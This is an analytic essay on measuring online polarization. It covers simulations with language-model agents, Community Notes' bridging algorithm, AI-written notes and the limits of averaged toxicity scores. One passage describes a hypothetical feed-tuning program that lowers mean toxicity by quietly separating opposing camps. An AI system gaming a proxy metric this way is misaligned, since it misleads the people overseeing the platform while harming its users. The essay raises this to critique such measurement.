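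Petter Törnberg's *How Digital Media Drive Affective Polarization through Partisan Sorting* (2022) suggests that meeting more distant people can also divide a society. Sorting means that differences in religion, taste or lifestyle that used to cut across party lines come to match them. In his model, people have a fixed party and several other traits that can change. They are more likely to interact with people who resemble them, and each interaction makes the two more alike, because one takes on a trait of the other.

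When people interact only with those nearby, places develop in different ways. In one village nearly everyone might hunt, whatever their party, while in the next nearly everyone cycles. A stranger couldn't guess how someone votes from whether they hunt, and left-wing and right-wing hunters have hunting in common. If these people start spending their time with others from the whole country, a left-wing hunter meets thousands of people who share her party but not her village, and she may pick up their habits. The same happens on the right. Party is the one trait that never changes, so the other traits gradually line up with it, until hunters mostly vote one way and cyclists the other, and the two sides have little left in common.

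An item classifier would register a series of agreeable exchanges in which people find common ground. But Törnberg's model also poses a problem for the system-level view. Encounters with people from outside one's own circle would seem to raise Cortico's variety indicator, but in the model they drive the sorting. An analyst who tracked only contact would record an improvement while the society divided.

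### A platform with simulated users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested how division might develop on a whole platform. They simulated 500 users, each run by a language model, mainly GPT-4o-mini. Each user had a persona based on a real respondent to the ANES voter survey, with an age, income, party, religion and interests. A language model then added an occupation and hobbies.

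At each step, a randomly chosen user could write a post about one of ten news headlines, repost something from their feed, or follow another user. A feed contained ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five from strangers. Larooij and Törnberg ran the simulation five times and looked at who followed whom after 10,000 steps in each run.

The network split along party lines, averaging −0.84 on an index that runs from −1 (all ties within a party) to 1 (all ties between parties). By the index's usual formula, about 92% of ties were within a party. Attention was also very unequal. The top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, and in one of the five runs it was practically zero.

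Larooij and Törnberg attribute the split to a loop between reposting and following, which can work without any single repost being extreme. Users repost what moves them, which is often partisan. The repost introduces the original author to new people, some of whom follow that author and then see and repost more of the author's posts.

The platform they describe as free of recommendation algorithms did rank posts by engagement in a simple way, since the five posts from strangers came from those with many reposts. The version that showed strangers' posts newest first is a better test of their claim. The parties were no less separate there, so the ranking was not what kept them apart in this simulation.

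That was one of six interventions, all in a stronger form than a commercial platform would probably adopt. The figures below are averages over five runs.

| Change to the platform | Followers of the top user | Reposts of the top post | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 243 | About 8% of ties cross party lines |
| Show strangers' posts newest first | 56 | 57 | Parties as separate as before; extreme users gain more influence |
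| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | 121 | No measurable change in separation or in the influence of extreme users |
| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | 181 | Little change; users still engage mostly with their own side |
| Favour posts that score well on empathy and reasoning | 168 | 180 | About 13% of ties cross party lines; extreme users lose much of their advantage |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | 169 | Users follow and repost more; little change in separation |
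| Hide biographies | 192 | 200 | Little change in separation |

Showing the newest posts first made attention much more equal because popularity no longer made posts more visible. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may have stood out more in a neutral feed. Seeing posts from the other party did not make the users repost them or follow their authors, even though favouring those posts should have been the most direct remedy for separation.

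Ranking posts by their individual scores for empathy and reasoning reduced separation the most. The simulation used Perspective's bridging attributes, the same kind of classifier that Jigsaw recommends to platforms. This is some support for the item-score approach, since ranking posts by their wording changed the shape of the network. But the ranking also had side effects that could not be seen in the scores. A small set of high-scoring posts took up much of the attention, so followers and reposts became slightly more concentrated overall, even though the top user and top post lost ground.

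The gain could also be partly due to chance, because there were so few runs. The index moved from an average of −0.84 to −0.74, but one of the five runs without any intervention also ended at −0.74.

### Runaway polarization

Klingborg, Mavor and Stewart (2026), in *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse*, used much simpler agents, which follow a formula instead of consulting a language model. A hundred of them post in threads about two topics and remember the last 50 opinions they read. Each agent treats those whose remembered opinions are closer than average to its own as its in-group and everyone else as its out-group. When it posts, it considers a random change of opinion and is more likely to adopt the change if it raises this quantity:

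U = (1 − s) × [(1 − p) × d_out − p × d_in] − s × d_self

Here d_out, d_in and d_self are the average distances from the out-group, the in-group and the agent's own past posts. s is the weight on consistency with the agent's past, and p is the weight on agreeing with its in-group relative to differing from its out-group.

Suppose the out-group is at −2 on some issue, while the agent, its in-group and its past posts are all at 1. The agent considers posting an opinion at 2. If s and p are both 0.4, U is 0.6 × 0.6 × 3 = 1.08 for staying and 0.6 × (0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1) − 0.4 × 1 = 0.80 for moving, so the agent will probably stay. If both weights are 0.2, U is 1.92 for staying and 2.20 for moving, so the agent will probably post the more extreme opinion, and its own attitude then shifts a fifth of the way toward that opinion. When agents in the out-group do the same, each group has a reason to become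 more extreme.

The platform sets limits on acceptable opinion, known as the Overton window, and an agent that goes beyond them pays a penalty of 0.5. If the limit in the example is 1.5, moving to 2 is now worth only 1.70, and the agent has reason to stay at 1. But the penalty is the same however far outside the agent goes. A jump to 3 is worth 1.98, which beats staying. (The model has another penalty, for opinions outside the range the agent has recently seen, which this example leaves out.)

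Klingborg and colleagues ran the model for the equivalent of up to 50 years and found three kinds of outcome. The agents reached a broad consensus, split into camps that stayed within the platform's limits, or split and moved beyond those limits, which the researchers call runaway polarization. The outcome depended largely on three conditions: weak attachment to past opinions, weak pull from the in-group, and attention bias, meaning that most new threads concern the same topic. Runaway polarization occurred in 80 to 100% of the simulations when at least two of these conditions held, and in at most 0.5% when fewer than two did. Because attention bias is a property of the whole set of threads, each thread about the popular topic may be reasonable on its own, and a scorer that reads them one by one would find no problem.

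The researchers then tried four interventions. Raising the penalty a hundredfold, giving both topics equal attention, and amplifying moderate figures whom everyone trusts each prevented at least 80% of cases of runaway polarization. The fourth, changing the limits to the width that best promoted consensus, worked badly. Widening them to that width prevented 23% of cases, while narrowing them to it increased runaway polarization by 83%.

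Reversing polarization was harder than preventing it. Once the camps had polarized, equal attention no longer helped. The higher penalty reversed the polarization in 52% of cases, and the moderate figures reversed it in all cases. The population's history therefore matters as well as its current rules. Two platforms could have the same rules and balance of topics today, yet one could be calm and the other divided into camps because it adopted them too late.

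Even the successful reversals were incomplete. Each agent in the model has more than one identity, as a person might think about schools both as a parent and as a taxpayer, and each identity has its own opinion. Under pressure, the agents stopped expressing their extreme opinions and expressed milder ones from another identity. They still held the extreme opinions, so someone who scored the posts would conclude that the platform had recovered. Klingborg and colleagues call this latent extremism, and later interventions left more of it.

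Differences between agents also mattered. When the agents varied in how much they cared about consistency or about their in-group, the most susceptible ones could set off polarization in everyone else. A population average would hide these agents.

### What depends on the agents behaving like people

An obvious objection is that the agents are not people. Larooij and Törnberg themselves call language-model agents black boxes that may carry biases from their training, and they consider such simulations even harder to match to real data than older ones. A model playing a Republican from Ohio may act out a stereotype and follow only other Republicans, while a real voter might also follow his sister and a football coach. The 92% figure would then be too high. The same patterns appeared with a Llama model and a DeepSeek model, so they probably don't come from a quirk of GPT-4o-mini, but all three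 models may have learned the same stereotypes from similar text.

How much a model's realism matters depends on the conclusion. Schelling's model needs very little realism to support its main conclusion, that a population can separate without anyone wanting separation or saying anything hostile. One working example is enough to refute the claim that division must come from hostile contributions, but it is not evidence that any actual city or platform divided this way.

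Törnberg's result about sorting also requires that people pick up habits from those who resemble them and that their party be more stable than their other traits. If many people changed party to match their friends, contact across the country would have a less predictable effect.

Larooij and Törnberg's general finding is that a platform can become divided even if its ranking algorithm contributes little. This depends mainly on users preferring to repost and follow their own side, which is plausible for many politically active people. Their results on which interventions worked best are much less secure, because they depend on fine details of how users respond. For example, hiding biographies might have failed because a language model guesses a writer's party from one post more easily than a person does. The simulation recorded follows and reposts, but not how users felt about each other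 or whether they enjoyed the platform enough to stay, so it has no bearing on affective polarization.

The advice to amplify moderates has another weakness. In Klingborg and colleagues' model, every agent counts these moderates as part of its own in-group, but the researchers acknowledge that a polarized society may have few or no such people. They offer their results as hypotheses to test. Latent extremism also depends on the assumption that people hold a separate opinion for each identity, since by definition it is zero for agents with only one opinion. Researchers could look for latent extremism by privately surveying people about views they no longer post.

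## The case for item scores built from many groups' judgements

Supporters of bridging still score each item, but they base the score on the reactions of people on different sides of a divide, so it reflects the population as well as the text.

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) applies this idea to anything that allocates attention, including recommender systems, online dialogues and meetings with a human facilitator. A feed ranked by engagement promotes a post that delights one camp by insulting the other, because the first camp shares it and the second replies in anger. Bridging would reward posts that help people in opposing camps understand and trust each other.

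Suppose a town has equal numbers of cyclists and drivers. A post mocking drivers gets 900 likes from cyclists and 100 from drivers, while a plan for a safer junction gets 300 from each. The mocking post wins on total likes, 1,000 to 600, but the junction plan wins 300 to 100 if each post's score is the smaller of its two counts. The same plan would score lower in a town whose drivers hated it.

Ovadya and Thorburn treat bridging as a property of the whole system rather than of a post. They model the relationships in a population, then look for signals a program could use to choose items and metrics that could show whether the choices worked. Approval from both sides is only a signal, so someone still has to check whether relationships improved.

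### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-known bridging score is the one used by Community Notes, a programme on X in which volunteers write short notes adding context to posts that may mislead. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X, a note is shown publicly if enough volunteers with different points of view rate it helpful.

The algorithm codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, describe how it predicts the rating that a given person will give a given note:

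predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean is a baseline for all ratings, and the rater intercept is higher for people who rate every note generously. The two factors place the rater and the note on a scale of opinion, and their product raises the prediction when both are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the approval that the other terms cannot account for, and it is the note's score.

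The algorithm has no information about how contributors vote in elections. It adjusts all these numbers together until its predictions closely match the actual ratings, with a penalty on large values. People who like and dislike the same notes end up with similar factors. Which side gets the negative numbers is arbitrary in principle, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that on X they mostly go to left-leaning raters. Meta's Community Notes, which runs on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, also uses people's ratings as a clue to whether their views differ.

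In the invented example below, the global mean is 0.2, all six raters are equally generous, and there is no penalty.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by four left-wing raters (factor −1) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Ratings by two right-wing raters (factor 1) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 1 |
| Plain average | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Note factor | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| Note intercept (the score) | 0.3 | 0.425 |

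Note A gets an average of 1 from raters on the left and 0 from raters on the right. The midpoint is 0.5, and subtracting the global mean of 0.2 leaves a score of 0.3. Note B's averages are 0.5 and 0.75, so its score is 0.625 − 0.2 = 0.425. Note A has the higher plain average only because most of the raters are on the left.

The score also depends on who gave which rating. If note A's two zeros had come from left-wing raters and everyone else had given it 1, the same six ratings would have produced a score of 0.55.

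The penalty shrinks the scores of notes with few ratings the most. Goyal and colleagues show that, for fixed factors, a note's score can be calculated by subtracting the global mean, the rater intercept and the product of the factors from each rating, adding up the results, and dividing by the number of ratings plus a constant. If the constant is 1, the penalty lowers note B's score from 2.55/6 = 0.425 to 2.55/7 = 0.364. With sixty raters and the same pattern of ratings, the score would be 25.5/61 = 0.418. The usual threshold for showing a note is 0.40, so note B would appear with sixty ratings but not with six.

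X has added several rules to this core. Under X's March 2025 Community Notes documentation, a note that qualifies waits at least 30 minutes before it appears. It can wait up to 180 minutes if a second model predicts that it will lose its Helpful status, but the main algorithm always determines the final status. The documentation also describes running several models side by side and a rule for rejecting notes that both sides dislike. A note becomes Not Helpful if raters on each side give it an average of 0.4 or less, the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less, and each side has at least three raters. With enough raters, a note with averages of 0.4 and 0.2 would be rejected, but the rule would not apply to one with 0.4 on both sides because its mean would be above 0.3.

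### Asking people or predicting their answers

A language model can also estimate what both sides would approve of. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with an arm called Diverse Approval, in which a model chose political posts that it predicted the average Republican and the average Democrat would both find valuable.

A model can guess how Republicans and Democrats would rate a post as soon as it appears, even if nobody would bother to rate it. But no actual Republican or Democrat has approved the post. If the model wrongly predicts what Republicans like, it will favour the wrong posts, and there are no ratings from real Republicans to correct it. The average member also poorly represents a party whose members disagree with each other.

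Community Notes offers some evidence on how well predictions match votes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the Community Writer, a program built by the team that runs the system. It drafts notes and uses models trained on past ratings to discard those that people would probably reject. Even after this filtering, between 7.9% and 10.5% of posts with a submitted note ended up with a Helpful one, depending on which of four feeds the post came from. Many of the others got too few ratings, so these figures understate the quality of the predictions, but they still suggest that predicted approval is a poor substitute for raters' actual judgements.

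### Scoring a whole list

A feed made of posts that both sides like can still be narrow. If people in both parties approve of posts about flood relief, the ten highest-scoring posts may all be about floods. Some researchers therefore score the whole list instead of each post.

Ghasemian and colleagues had language models reorder YouTube's recommendations and measured how widely the top videos in each list were spread across the political spectrum. They used Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of videos in each political category. With five categories and base-2 logarithms, ten videos score 0 if they all come from one category, 1 if they are split evenly between two, and 2.32 if they are split evenly among all five. When the prompt asked only for a good match with the user's viewing history, the reordered lists were more relevant but ideologically narrower.

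A video has no diversity score of its own. A conservative video adds diversity to a list of liberal ones but adds none to a list that is already conservative. Entropy also doesn't account for the distance between categories, so five far-left and five far-right videos score the same as five far-left and five moderately left ones.

RADio, a set of metrics for news recommendation that Sanne Vrijenhoek and colleagues published in 2022, instead compares a list of recommended articles with a reference. For example, an editor might want parties to appear in proportion to their seats in parliament. RADio then computes how far the parties' shares of the articles diverge from their shares of seats, with more weight on articles near the top of the list. The editor has to defend the choice of reference, because one based on seats would leave out a new party that hasn't won any.

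Another RADio metric compares the lists that different users receive. Two users can each get a perfectly balanced list and have no stories in common, and only comparing their lists would reveal this.

### Notes that never get a verdict

A score based on votes depends on having enough voters. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. Only 10.0% became visible on a post, and 30.2% of those later disappeared, so about 7% of all notes appeared and stayed. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of health-related notes never left the status "Needs More Ratings". *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated Helpful had been falling since May 2024, which suggests that writers may give up if most of their notes never appear.

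Notes reach Helpful status less often in languages with fewer notes. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison across languages, reports that an average of 10.9% of notes reached Helpful in languages with more than 1,000 notes, and 7.34% in languages with 100 to 999. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no Helpful notes.

More raters would solve only part of this. Miller and colleagues put the practical minimum for Helpful status at ten ratings, and 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer. Some of the other 46% had plenty of support, but only from one side. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of data up to March 2026, explains that the algorithm leaves such notes pending in case the other side comes to support them. An analyst who finds no verdict therefore can't tell from the status alone whether raters ignored a note or disagreed about it.

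Verdicts also take time. Notes that became Helpful did so a median of 6.2 hours after someone wrote them, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). Readers wait longer, because someone has to notice the post and write the note first. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median of 18.1 hours from post to visible note, while half of a post's reposts typically happen within 6.25 hours. X's waiting period adds to the delay, but it exists to stop notes from appearing briefly and then vanishing.

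Arora and colleagues propose reusing notes when a claim comes up again. They searched Bluesky, a rival network, for 340 claims that had Helpful notes on X. They found 140 of the claims, in 916 posts, and 47.8% of those posts appeared after a Helpful note already existed. In a test on the live stream of posts, 72.6% of their program's matches were correct.

Reuse would save hours of waiting, but it would also change what the score means. A note is rated Helpful on X because different kinds of X contributors approved of it. Bluesky's users did not vote on the note, and they may divide along other lines.

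### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, developers have been able to run AI programs that propose notes on X, and people still rate the notes. R Street found that 18.0% of AI-written notes reached Helpful status by March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human-written ones. Indicator reported that by May eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of all visible notes.

Indicator objects that a project meant to broaden the range of voices now depends on a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, whose programs favour certain languages and topics. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, replied that the growing number of visible AI notes shows that people clearly value them. His colleagues report that the daily number of Helpful notes from all writers rose by 86.0% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June 2026 their Community Writer produced 52% of the Helpful notes while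 using 22% of the ratings.

The evidence so far suggests that AI writers have not simply replaced people. R Street found that human volunteers kept writing about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month through March. In June, 30% of the posts with a Helpful note had no AI-proposed note. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) predicted that people would remain useful for breaking news, niche subjects and topics that AI writers overlook.

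AI and human writers choose different posts, so the higher success rate doesn't prove that AI notes are better. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave the AI notes more positive ratings on average, though the difference was smallest among right-leaning raters. But only 13.07% of the AI notes reached Helpful, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. The AI usually had to wait until users had flagged a post, so its notes tended to arrive later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. The penalty on notes with few ratings then lowered their scores. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

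X has also tried combining the two. In "collaborative notes", introduced in February 2026, a language model writes a draft and revises it after people suggest changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that the revisions generally improved the notes. Collaborative notes still reached Helpful status less often than notes by people or AI alone, largely because too few people took part.

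Coleman is right that raters remain in charge, but they can only judge the notes they are given. The Community Writer tries to pick posts on which a note will succeed. In the largest feed, the posts it considered included 73.4% of those with a Helpful human note, and its filter cut this to 55.8%. Selecting posts this way saves raters' time, but it may also steer notes away from the most divisive posts, where a note that both sides accept would be hardest to write and perhaps most valuable.

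### Strategic raters and the choice of divide

People who know that their votes count may vote to get the result they want. Columbia Journalism Review describes how Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel, asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on its own X post as unhelpful. The note had gained Helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it, and lost it about a day later. The Tow Center, which investigated the case, found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing fits a successful campaign, although many notes lose their status without any known campaign.

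The algorithm gives some protection because it treats one side's rejection of the other side's notes as predictable and discounts those ratings. But it starts newcomers near the middle of the scale, so, as Goyal and colleagues point out, a partisan with few past ratings looks like a neutral judge, whose vote affects the score most.

One proposal gives more weight to people whose ratings, after allowing for ideology, usually agree with the scores that notes receive overall. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, this method needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard method's accuracy on heavily rated notes. Simulated attacks also shifted its scores much less. But accuracy here cannot mean agreement with the truth, because there is no accepted list of good notes. A specialist who often sees a mistake that other raters miss could lose influence.

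The standard model also assumes one main divide. Goyal and colleagues defend this with evidence from the US Congress, where a single left–right scale explains over 83% of the variation in votes. They add that a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of notes, so a model with more dimensions might fit noise. These are good reasons to assume one divide in American politics, but notes also concern countries where religion, language or region matters more than party.

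Suppose a note takes sides in a dispute between two religious communities, and nine out of ten raters belong to the larger one. The larger community's left-wing and right-wing members both approve of the note, while nearly everyone in the smaller community rejects it. If the algorithm has learned only the left–right scale, it will treat the note as having broad support. A second factor for religion could reveal this division if enough people from the smaller community rate notes.

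### Agreeing about a note and getting along

Two camps can agree about a note without thinking any better of each other. Supporters of both parties may, for example, approve of a note explaining that a photo of a shark on a flooded motorway is fake. Much of the research on Community Notes concerns what happens to the posts. Miller and colleagues, for instance, cite a finding that reposts drop by 46% after a note appears. That drop is a benefit if the post is false, but it doesn't measure how the camps feel about each other.

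A growing number of Helpful notes also doesn't mean that people agree more, because writers may have moved to easier topics. Among human-written notes, R Street found that 5.7% of those about politics reached Helpful, compared with 11.2% of those about celebrities and entertainment. At these rates, 500 notes on each topic would produce about 85 Helpful ones. If writers switched to 200 on politics and 800 on celebrities, the total would rise to 101 even if nobody's views had changed.

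The algorithm estimates where raters stand, but these estimates don't reliably measure the distance between camps. Doubling every rater factor and halving every note factor leaves all the predictions unchanged, and the penalty determines which version the algorithm reports. A smaller spread of rater factors could therefore come from a change in the settings or in the mix of notes. The raters are also volunteers. To find out whether the camps have moved closer, researchers would have to ask members of both, including the many who have never rated a note.

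## What an average of item scores cannot show

People usually average item scores to get one figure for a whole forum, whether the scores come from a toxicity classifier or from the votes of opposing camps. The mean stays the same if the same posts come from different authors, reach different readers or answer different people, even though such changes can completely alter the forum's polarization and fragmentation. The forums in the argument below are imaginary, and their classifier makes no mistakes.

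### Why rearranging the posts leaves the mean alone

Call the scores of n posts s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. Their mean is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

and nothing in this formula records who wrote a post, who read it or whom it answered. If two authors swap posts, the same numbers go into the sum. The same is true of the median, the share of posts above a threshold and any other figure that an analyst can compute from the scores alone. This is why, in the example of Ann, Bob, Carl and Dora, no such figure could show whether they were replying to their own side or to the other.

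Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, illustrate Wimsatt's idea of emergence with two examples. The concentration of a fluid doesn't change when its particles are rearranged, but two toothpicks can catapult a raisin only if someone stacks them. Mean toxicity, like concentration, doesn't depend on how the items are arranged, so it can't show how much contact there is between camps, which does depend on arrangement.

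### Twelve polite replies

Eight people on a town forum are discussing a bypass that four support and four oppose. They write 12 replies, all as harmless as "Where did you read that?", and each scores 0.1 for toxicity. If the camps keep to themselves, one reply might pass between each pair within a camp. If the camps mix, six of the replies might go to someone on the other side, in a conversation that links all eight people. Or the camps might split into four pairs of like-minded friends, with three replies in each pair.

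Many researchers measure this kind of separation with the E–I index, which David Krackhardt and Robert Stern introduced in 1988 in a study of how organisations cope with crises. *Are we always in strife?* (2022), a study of echo chambers on Australian Twitter, gives the formula as

E–I = (E − I) / (E + I)

where E is the number of external ties, in this case replies between camps, and I is the number of internal ones. Like the index that Larooij and Törnberg used for their simulated platform, it runs from −1 (all ties within camps) to 1 (all ties between them). For the separate camps it is (0 − 12)/12 = −1, and for the mixed conversation it is (6 − 6)/12 = 0.

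| | Two separate camps | Mixed conversation | Four separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean toxicity | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Replies between camps | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| E–I index | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Groups with no contact between them | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The mean item score is the same in all three cases. The E–I index distinguishes the mixed conversation from the other two, but it is −1 whether there are two isolated groups or four, so an analyst studying fragmentation also has to count the groups.

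Real discussions can reach both ends of the scale. *From the CDC to emerging infectious disease publics* (2025) examines 16 clusters of discussion about health crises and reports several with an index of −1, where people interacted only with those who shared their stance. In one cluster the index was 1, so every interaction was between people who disagreed. *Politicized Attention Shifts Amplify Polarization in the Information Ecosystem during California Wildfires* (2026) applies the index to replies and reposts. Like the table, it counts repeated contact, so two people who write to each other every day count for more than two who do so once. It identifies groups from the pattern of interaction, whereas the bypass example groups people by their opinions.

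An index of 0 doesn't mean that people ignore which camp others belong to. Everyone on the bypass forum has three allies and four opponents, so if they chose partners at random, four replies in seven would cross between camps and the index would be about 0.14. Random choice would give a higher index if each group were a smaller part of the population. *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy* (2022) found a positive index for email between teams, even though two members of the same team were more likely to be in contact than two people from different teams. The index was positive because people had far more colleagues outside their team than inside it.

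The index also counts an insult to an opponent as contact. *Separating Polarization from Noise* (Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, 2021) treats structural measures as suitable for networks whose links represent something positive, such as friendship or endorsement, but a reply may be hostile. Item scores can help detect that hostility. If the six replies between camps scored 0.9 instead of 0.1, the index would still be 0, but the mean would rise to 0.5 and an analyst would know that something was wrong.

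Stępień, Janik and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Polarization Is It?*, ran a similar test on a real network, using opinions instead of toxicity scores. They took a record of calls and text messages among about 200 students and rewired the links by computer so that students were increasingly linked to others whose parents had similar incomes. Each student kept the same opinions and number of contacts. An index based only on opinions didn't change, while a measure of how strongly the links cluster into groups rose sharply.

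Stępień and colleagues regard an unchanged measure as the right result, because income was almost unrelated to the students' opinions and sorting by income does not divide people by opinion. Someone who uses "polarization" to mean separation would expect a good measure to rise. A measure that ignores who is linked to whom is therefore flawed only when the analyst wants to know about the links.

The index stayed the same because the students' opinions stayed the same. In other simulations by the same team, people moved toward the opinions of their contacts, and the surrounding network then had a modest effect on the opinion-only index. Similarly, forum users who start talking to their opponents may write differently a month later, and their new posts will have new scores.

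### Strong opinions in one camp or two

Other scores besides toxicity have this problem. Suppose a classifier rates how strongly people take a side on the bypass, from 0 to 1, but doesn't record which side. On a scale from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour), half the town stands at −0.5 and the other half at 0.5. The mean strength of opinion is 0.5, the same as it would be if the whole town stood at 0.5.

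The variance, the average squared distance from the mean position, differs between the two towns. It is 0.25 in the divided town, where the mean position is 0 and everyone is 0.5 away from it, and 0 in the unanimous town. *Opinion dynamics on directed complex networks* (2022) defines polarization as a distribution of opinions with two peaks and a variance that is not small. *Polarisation in increasingly connected societies* (2025) associates polarized societies with high variance and the lack of a neutral attitude that could serve as common ground.

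Having the classifier record the side as well as the strength solves this problem if each person writes one post, because each score is then one person's position. It can fail when people write more than one. Suppose that 100 people write two posts each, and that 100 of the posts score −0.5 and 100 score 0.5. Half the people may have written two posts against the bypass and half two in favour, or everyone may have written one of each because they all think it would cut traffic but ruin the woods. The variance of people's average positions is 0.25 in the first case and 0 in the second, but the 200 scores are the same. The analyst needs to know who wrote each post to tell whether the town is divided or ambivalent.

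Spread also differs from disagreement between people who are in contact. *Disagreement and Polarization in Two-Party Social Networks* (2019) measures polarization by how far opinions lie from the average, and disagreement by the squared differences between people who are linked. If the eight people from the bypass forum are split with four at −0.5 and four at 0.5, their total squared distance from the average is 8 × 0.25 = 2, whoever replies to whom. If each reply counts as a link, disagreement is 0 when people reply only within their own camp. It is 6 when the camps mix, because each of the six replies between camps links two people one point apart and so adds 1.

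### How a lower mean can reward separation

Every reply on the bypass forum was equally polite, but perhaps people are usually ruder to opponents than to allies. A larger forum might have 100 replies between camps, with an average rudeness score of 0.4, and 100 within camps, with an average of 0.1. The overall mean is 0.25. A year later there are 20 replies between camps and 180 within them, with the same average scores, so the mean is (20 × 0.4 + 180 × 0.1)/200 = 0.13. The mean has almost halved although neither kind of reply has become more polite, and replies between the camps have fallen by 80%.

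If q is the share of replies that cross between camps, the mean on this forum is

mean = 0.1 + 0.3q

so each reply that goes to an ally instead of an opponent lowers the mean by 0.3/200 = 0.0015. A manager whose bonus depended on the mean would earn a little more each time. So would a program that tried small changes to the feed and kept whichever ones lowered the mean. With nothing to oppose it, such a program would continue until no reply crossed between camps and the mean was 0.1. Nobody would have to want the camps apart, or even know that the forum had camps.

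The manager could reach 0.13 honestly by keeping all 100 replies between camps and making them kinder. Their average would have to fall from 0.4 to 0.16, a 60% cut that would be hard to get from people arguing with their opponents. Separating the camps is probably an easier way to earn the bonus. Papachristou and Kleinberg (2025) point out in *Quantifying and Mitigating Consensus Disparity in Social and Information Networks* that platforms don't control users' private opinions but do influence who interacts with whom through their recommendations.

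The incentive depends on which replies are ruder. In a party's own forum during a bitter leadership contest, members might save their worst insults for each other and be civil to the few outsiders who visit. More contact with outsiders would then lower the mean. To find out which incentive it has, a platform has to average replies within groups and replies between groups separately.

A platform that acts on individual scores can lower the mean without separating the camps. The average of 0.4 for replies between camps might come from 40 abusive replies at 0.85 and 60 civil ones at 0.1. Hiding only the abusive replies would lower the forum's mean to 0.1 and keep the 60 civil ones. Separating the camps completely would also lower the mean to 0.1, but it would leave no replies between them. Scoring individual replies makes the first, better option possible, but someone who sees only the mean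 can't tell which option the platform chose.

### Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy

The mean can fall even when people become ruder to everyone. Suppose that during the same year the average toxicity score rises from 0.4 to 0.5 for replies between camps and from 0.1 to 0.12 for replies within camps. With 20 replies between camps and 180 within them, the mean is (10 + 21.6)/200 = 0.158. The forum could report a 37% fall in toxicity even though both kinds of reply had become more toxic. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every subgroup can reverse in the total because the subgroups have changed in size.

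Knowing both the overall amount of contact and the overall toxicity would not be enough to detect this. *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* describes how Robinson used a two-by-two table to show that many different sets of cell values can have the same row and column totals. On a forum with 200 replies, an analyst might know that 100 crossed between camps and that 40 were toxic. The toxic replies could all be between camps or all within them. If people kept behaving the same way, separating the camps would reduce toxicity in the first case and increase it in the second.

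Robinson warned in 1950 of what became known as the ecological fallacy, according to *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation*. This is the mistake of assuming that a relation between groups also holds between individuals. Suppose that forums with more contact between opposing camps have less toxicity. It doesn't follow that people are politer to their opponents than to their allies. Those forums may have stricter moderators, who make everyone politer and so persuade opponents to stay.

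Treating a low average as proof of a healthy debate is closer to the reverse mistake, which *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research* calls the atomistic fallacy. This means assuming that a relation between individuals also holds between groups. Within a forum, members who receive fewer insults may well feel warmer toward the other party. But a forum with few insults won't necessarily have warmer members than a forum with many, because the insults may have stopped when the camps stopped talking to each other.

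### Keeping track of who replied to whom

Defenders of item scores have a strong argument that the scores can be used to measure the system. A platform usually knows who wrote each post, who saw it and which post it answered, and it can store this information with the score. Chowdhury and colleagues did part of this when they scored each tweet together with the one it answered.

Even the E–I index is an average if each reply is labelled with the camps of the person replying and the person being answered. It is the mean score when every reply between camps counts as 1 and every reply within a camp counts as −1. Wimsatt makes the related point that how far a property counts as a mere sum of its parts can depend on how one divides the system into parts. Contact between camps is a sum over a forum's parts if those parts are the labelled replies, but it is not a sum of anything contained in the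 texts alone.

These labels are not enough to measure fragmentation. On the bypass forum, the two separate camps and the four separate pairs each consist of 12 replies within camps, so telling them apart requires tracing who is connected to whom across the whole network.

Labels are enough to remove the reward for separation. The platform can average replies between camps and replies within camps separately, then combine the two averages with fixed weights, such as one half each. Epidemiologists use a similar adjustment to compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations. In the forum where contact fell by 80% and manners stayed the same, the adjusted mean is still 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. In the forum where everyone became ruder, it rises from 0.25 to 0.31.

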